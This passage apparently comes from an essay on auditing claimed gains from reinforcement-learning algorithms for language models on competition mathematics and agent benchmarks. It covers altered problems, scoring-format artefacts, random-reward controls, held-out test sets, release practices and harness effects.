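The abstract reports that the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These figures use the strict score, which requires a model to solve all five versions of a problem and so falls even if the model has memorized nothing. A model with a 90% chance of solving each version has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of solving all five. Light-R1's loose score is almost the same as its original score, so nearly all of its strict decline comes from having to be right five times. The averages also include Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was not trained with reinforcement learning and had the largest decline on two of the three tests. For the five trained 7B models, the loose score fell by an average of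 10.5% on AMC, 14.1% on AIME 2024 and 10.3% on AIME 2025.

A fairer strict test would compare a model's results on five versions of a problem, each with different numbers, with its results on five attempts at the original. If the model solves the original all five times but misses some of the altered versions, the misses are due to the changed numbers.

Altering the benchmark problems can shrink or increase the measured gain from training. Oat-Zero's gain over its base model fell from 23.2 points to 14.4 on AIME 2024 (loose score), but rose from 28.7 to 31.7 on AMC, where the base model lost more points than Oat-Zero did. Altered problems can also reverse a comparison between methods. SRPO beat DAPO by 3.9 points on the original AIME 2024 problems and trailed by 4.0 on the altered ones. Each of the four scores has a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points per pass, so this reversal is only weak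 evidence, but anyone checking an algorithmic gain should look for reversals like it.

The test is easy to use because Yao and colleagues have released it. Extending it to other problems takes more work, since someone has to derive each answer as a formula by hand. Yao and colleagues could alter only 24 of the 30 problems from 2024 and 25 of the 30 from 2025. New numbers may also make the arithmetic harder or easier, and a model that has memorized a problem's method rather than its answer will still pass.

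### Other subjects, read by a second program

Testing a model on new contest problems, or on old problems with new numbers, can't detect narrow training. The near-zero Oracle Performance Gap showed that models do about as well on new competition problems as on the ones they practiced. Detecting narrow training requires tests in other subjects. Those tests can also mislead, and *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect by scoring the same answers twice.

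On one multiple-choice science question, Qwen2.5-7B ended its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model gave the same answer but put the B in a box. One scoring program, which reads only boxed answers, marked the original model wrong. Over 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that also reads answers stated in the text.

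Lyu repeated this with four pairs of models, before and after training, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Scoring programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points, but the gain was only 4.0 points when Lyu's own program read both models' answers in the same way. Format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain. Using independent language models to read a sample of the answers gave a similar share, 77%, so the estimate doesn't depend much on Lyu's program. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the programs that read only boxed answers showed almost no false gain, because both models already boxed almost every answer.

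The result doesn't apply to every model, since almost none of the gain came from format in one 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. It also concerns the gain from training, not the gap between two trained models. One trained model may still box its answers more often than another in an unfamiliar subject, which anyone with the stored answers can check in minutes on an ordinary computer, without running either model. Programming tests avoid the problem because they run the code.

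### A random-reward run and a second model family

Some gains appear even when the reward is random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in RLVR, describes the cause as unsettled but concludes that a benchmark released before the model can make any reward look useful. The obvious control is to repeat the training with rewards assigned by coin flip and measure how much of the gain remains.

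A comparison of two algorithms should include a random-reward run for each. If the new algorithm beats GRPO by three points with correct rewards and also by three points with random ones, its advantage probably doesn't come from learning more from correct answers. The difference between correct and random rewards should be clearer on newly generated problems, as it was on RandomCalculation, where Wu and colleagues found steady improvement only with correct rewards.

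A single random run can mislead in either direction. In one set of 32 runs with OLMo 2, Mao and colleagues saw scores fall in 25 and rise in 6. A team that did only one run would probably have seen the score fall, but had almost a one-in-five chance of seeing it rise. Each extra run takes as much compute as the original experiment.

Repeating the comparison with a second model family takes even more compute, because both algorithms need several new runs. It detects gains that depend on what one base model learned in pretraining, as Qwen's gains from random rewards seem to. A failure to replicate is harder to interpret, because the second model may be too weak to find correct answers to reinforce, or the settings may suit only the first. The comparison is informative only if ordinary GRPO clearly improves the second model.

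### Setting the final test aside before training

Most of these checks happen after a team has measured a gain. It can avoid some of them by dividing its problems into three sets before it begins. It trains on the first, uses the second to choose settings, prompts and checkpoints, and tests on the third only after making all its choices.

*RLiD* (2026), a study of agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, comes close to this arrangement. It uses one set of 256 puzzles for selection, reports results on a benchmark of 128, and keeps a separate set of 1,024 for the finished models. For the newer experiments, it also compares a digital fingerprint of each model file before and after the final evaluation to detect any change. In one comparison, the simpler of two training recipes led 91.0% to 89.8% on the selection puzzles, a difference of only three puzzles, but trailed 89.8% to 91.9%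 on the benchmark. If the researchers had used the benchmark to choose, they would have picked the other recipe and reported a lead that might have been luck.

To test a new variant of GRPO, a team could train on a public collection of competition problems, with duplicates removed, and use a few hundred problems from other contests as the selection set. The final test should come from contests held after the base model's release. It is better to keep each contest within one set, because splitting it could put related problems in different sets. The variant and the original GRPO have to follow the same plan, with the same number of settings to try. If the team adjusts its algorithm after disappointing final scores, that test has become part of the selection set, and the team has to wait for new contests or find other problems.

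The final test also has to be large enough. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robotics contest in which the three leading entries scored 0.987, 0.986 and 0.987 on 50 public starting positions per task. The organizers reran all three on 1,000 unpublished positions per task, which they had fixed in advance, and the scores were 0.988, 0.982 and 0.978. Every difference was statistically significant, and one of the entries that had tied for the top public score came third. Using 20 times as many positions cut the standard error by a factor of about 4.5. Small gains are hard to confirm in competition mathematics partly because it has no simulator that can generate a thousand new problems.

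### Auditing a claim of 2.5 points

Suppose a paper introduces a variant of GRPO and compares it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with each algorithm. On AIME 2024, with 16 answers per problem, GRPO scores 30.0% and the variant scores 32.5%. These numbers are invented, but a gain of this size is typical.

The first checks require only the paper. Sixteen answers to each of thirty problems make 480 answers per model, so the gain amounts to 12 more correct answers, 156 instead of 144. If these models vary from pass to pass as much as R1-Distill-1.5B does, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points. The gain is about 1.5 standard errors, and sampling luck alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. The baseline looks reasonable, since Hochlehnert and colleagues scored three other models trained from the same base at 22.7%, 28.0% and 30.7%. The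 paper should also state how many versions the team tried. If the team tried ten and reported the best, the gain is no larger than luck would predict.

Comparing the stored answers problem by problem takes a few minutes and can show where the gain came from. For example, a variant may gain 12 correct answers across 30 problems, with 11 of them from a single problem that went from 2 correct answers in 16 to 13. The variant then gained only one correct answer on the other 29 problems combined. Rescoring the answers with a second program will show whether the remaining difference comes from answer formatting.

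If the team has released both models, a reader can generate 256 answers per problem in a few hours on one GPU, which reduces the sampling error to about 0.4 points. If the gap stays near 2.5 points, it is real for these two models on these thirty problems, but if it shrinks to half a point, the claim is wrong.

The altered AIME 2024 problems are a natural next test because they keep the original topics and change only the numbers. New contests come after that. The 2025 editions of AIME, HMMT, BRUMO and CMIMC (the last two are also university-run) have 130 problems, and AIME and HMMT 2026 bring the total to 193. With 64 answers per problem, the standard error is about 1.1 points if the true difference between the algorithms has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems. That is precise enough to detect a gain of 2.5 points, but the gain should be smaller on harder problems. Where the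 baseline scores 9%, the same improvement in odds raises the score by only about 1 point. Finding no difference would therefore prove little, but a deficit of two points would count clearly against the variant.

Training again is worthwhile only after that. A run of this size took Liu and colleagues 27 hours on eight graphics processors, so three new runs of each algorithm would take about a week. The new average should exclude the original pair of runs, because their result prompted the check. Whether three runs are enough depends on how much the results vary. The power formula gives about 10 runs per algorithm to detect a gain of 2.5 points if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, and about 63 if it is 5.

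| Check, from cheapest to dearest | Result that supports the claim | Result that sinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper closely | Few versions tried, normal baseline score | Best of many versions, or other teams' plain GRPO scores higher |
| Rescore the stored answers | Gain spread over many problems, same with a second program | Gain comes from one problem or from formatting |
| Generate 256 answers per problem | Gap stays near 2.5 points | Gap shrinks to about zero |
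| Altered problems and new contests | Variant clearly ahead on both | Lead vanishes when only the numbers change, or the variant is clearly behind on new contests |
| Retrain both algorithms | New runs average a clear gain | New runs average about zero, with a margin that excludes 2.5 |
| Tune the baseline as much as the variant | Variant still ahead | Tuned GRPO catches up |
| Train both with random rewards | Lead disappears without correct rewards | Lead is just as large |
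| Repeat with a second model family | Variant ahead again | GRPO improves the new model and the variant does worse |

A bad result in the last row rules out only a general claim, and the variant may still be the better choice for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Running all eight checks can also produce false alarms. If each check had a 5% chance of going against a good method by bad luck, and the checks were independent, at least one would do so about a third of the time. It helps to decide in advance which result will settle the question. For this claim, it should be the average gain over new training runs, measured on problems that played no part in choosing the method.

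### What a paper should release

Most of the cheap checks are possible only if the team has published more than a table of scores. Without the trained models, Chandak and colleagues could not rescore the papers they criticized. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend releasing the code, prompts and outputs, and they packaged their own software so that others can run it unchanged. To make the full audit possible, a paper on a new algorithm should release:

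- every answer to every test problem, from both algorithms, with the program that scored it
- the final checkpoints of both algorithms, since people often release only the new method's model
- the training settings and problem lists, and the evaluation prompt, temperature, length limit and software versions
- the scores of every training seed, including runs that failed
- the number of versions and settings tried for each algorithm, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint

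The model's answers are the most valuable item to share for the effort involved. They are ordinary text files, and others can use them to recalculate the uncertainty, try another scoring program and find out which problems produced the gain.

### Agent benchmarks

All of this applies to agents too, but an agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compares the score tables that four companies published with new models in September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic's table gives Claude Opus 5 26.9%, and Meta's gives it 50.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 19.6% in one and 46.7% in the other. Marie attributes gaps of this size to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. Companies also copy competitors' scores from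 one another's announcements, so two numbers in the same row may come from different experiments.

Changing the harness doesn't always affect scores much. Dekoninck and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on research mathematics with three different harnesses and got scores between 40.4% and 42.7%. But a single limit can have a large effect. On Project Euler, a set of mathematical programming problems, they at first allowed 20 tool calls per problem. Raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%. Scores changed less for models that had kept more closely to the old limit.

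Giving both models the same harness is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Every model had the same limit of 20 calls on Project Euler, and the limit still favored some over others. A new training algorithm could raise an agent's score in the same way if it happened to teach the agent to use fewer calls. That would be a real improvement, but not evidence that the agent can solve more problems. A team can check by running both agents with a low call limit and a high one. If the gain appears only with the low limit, the new algorithm has taught the agent to use fewer calls. The team should also report how often each agent reached the limit and release complete logs of the agents' actions, because a final answer doesn't reveal whether the model or the harness failed.
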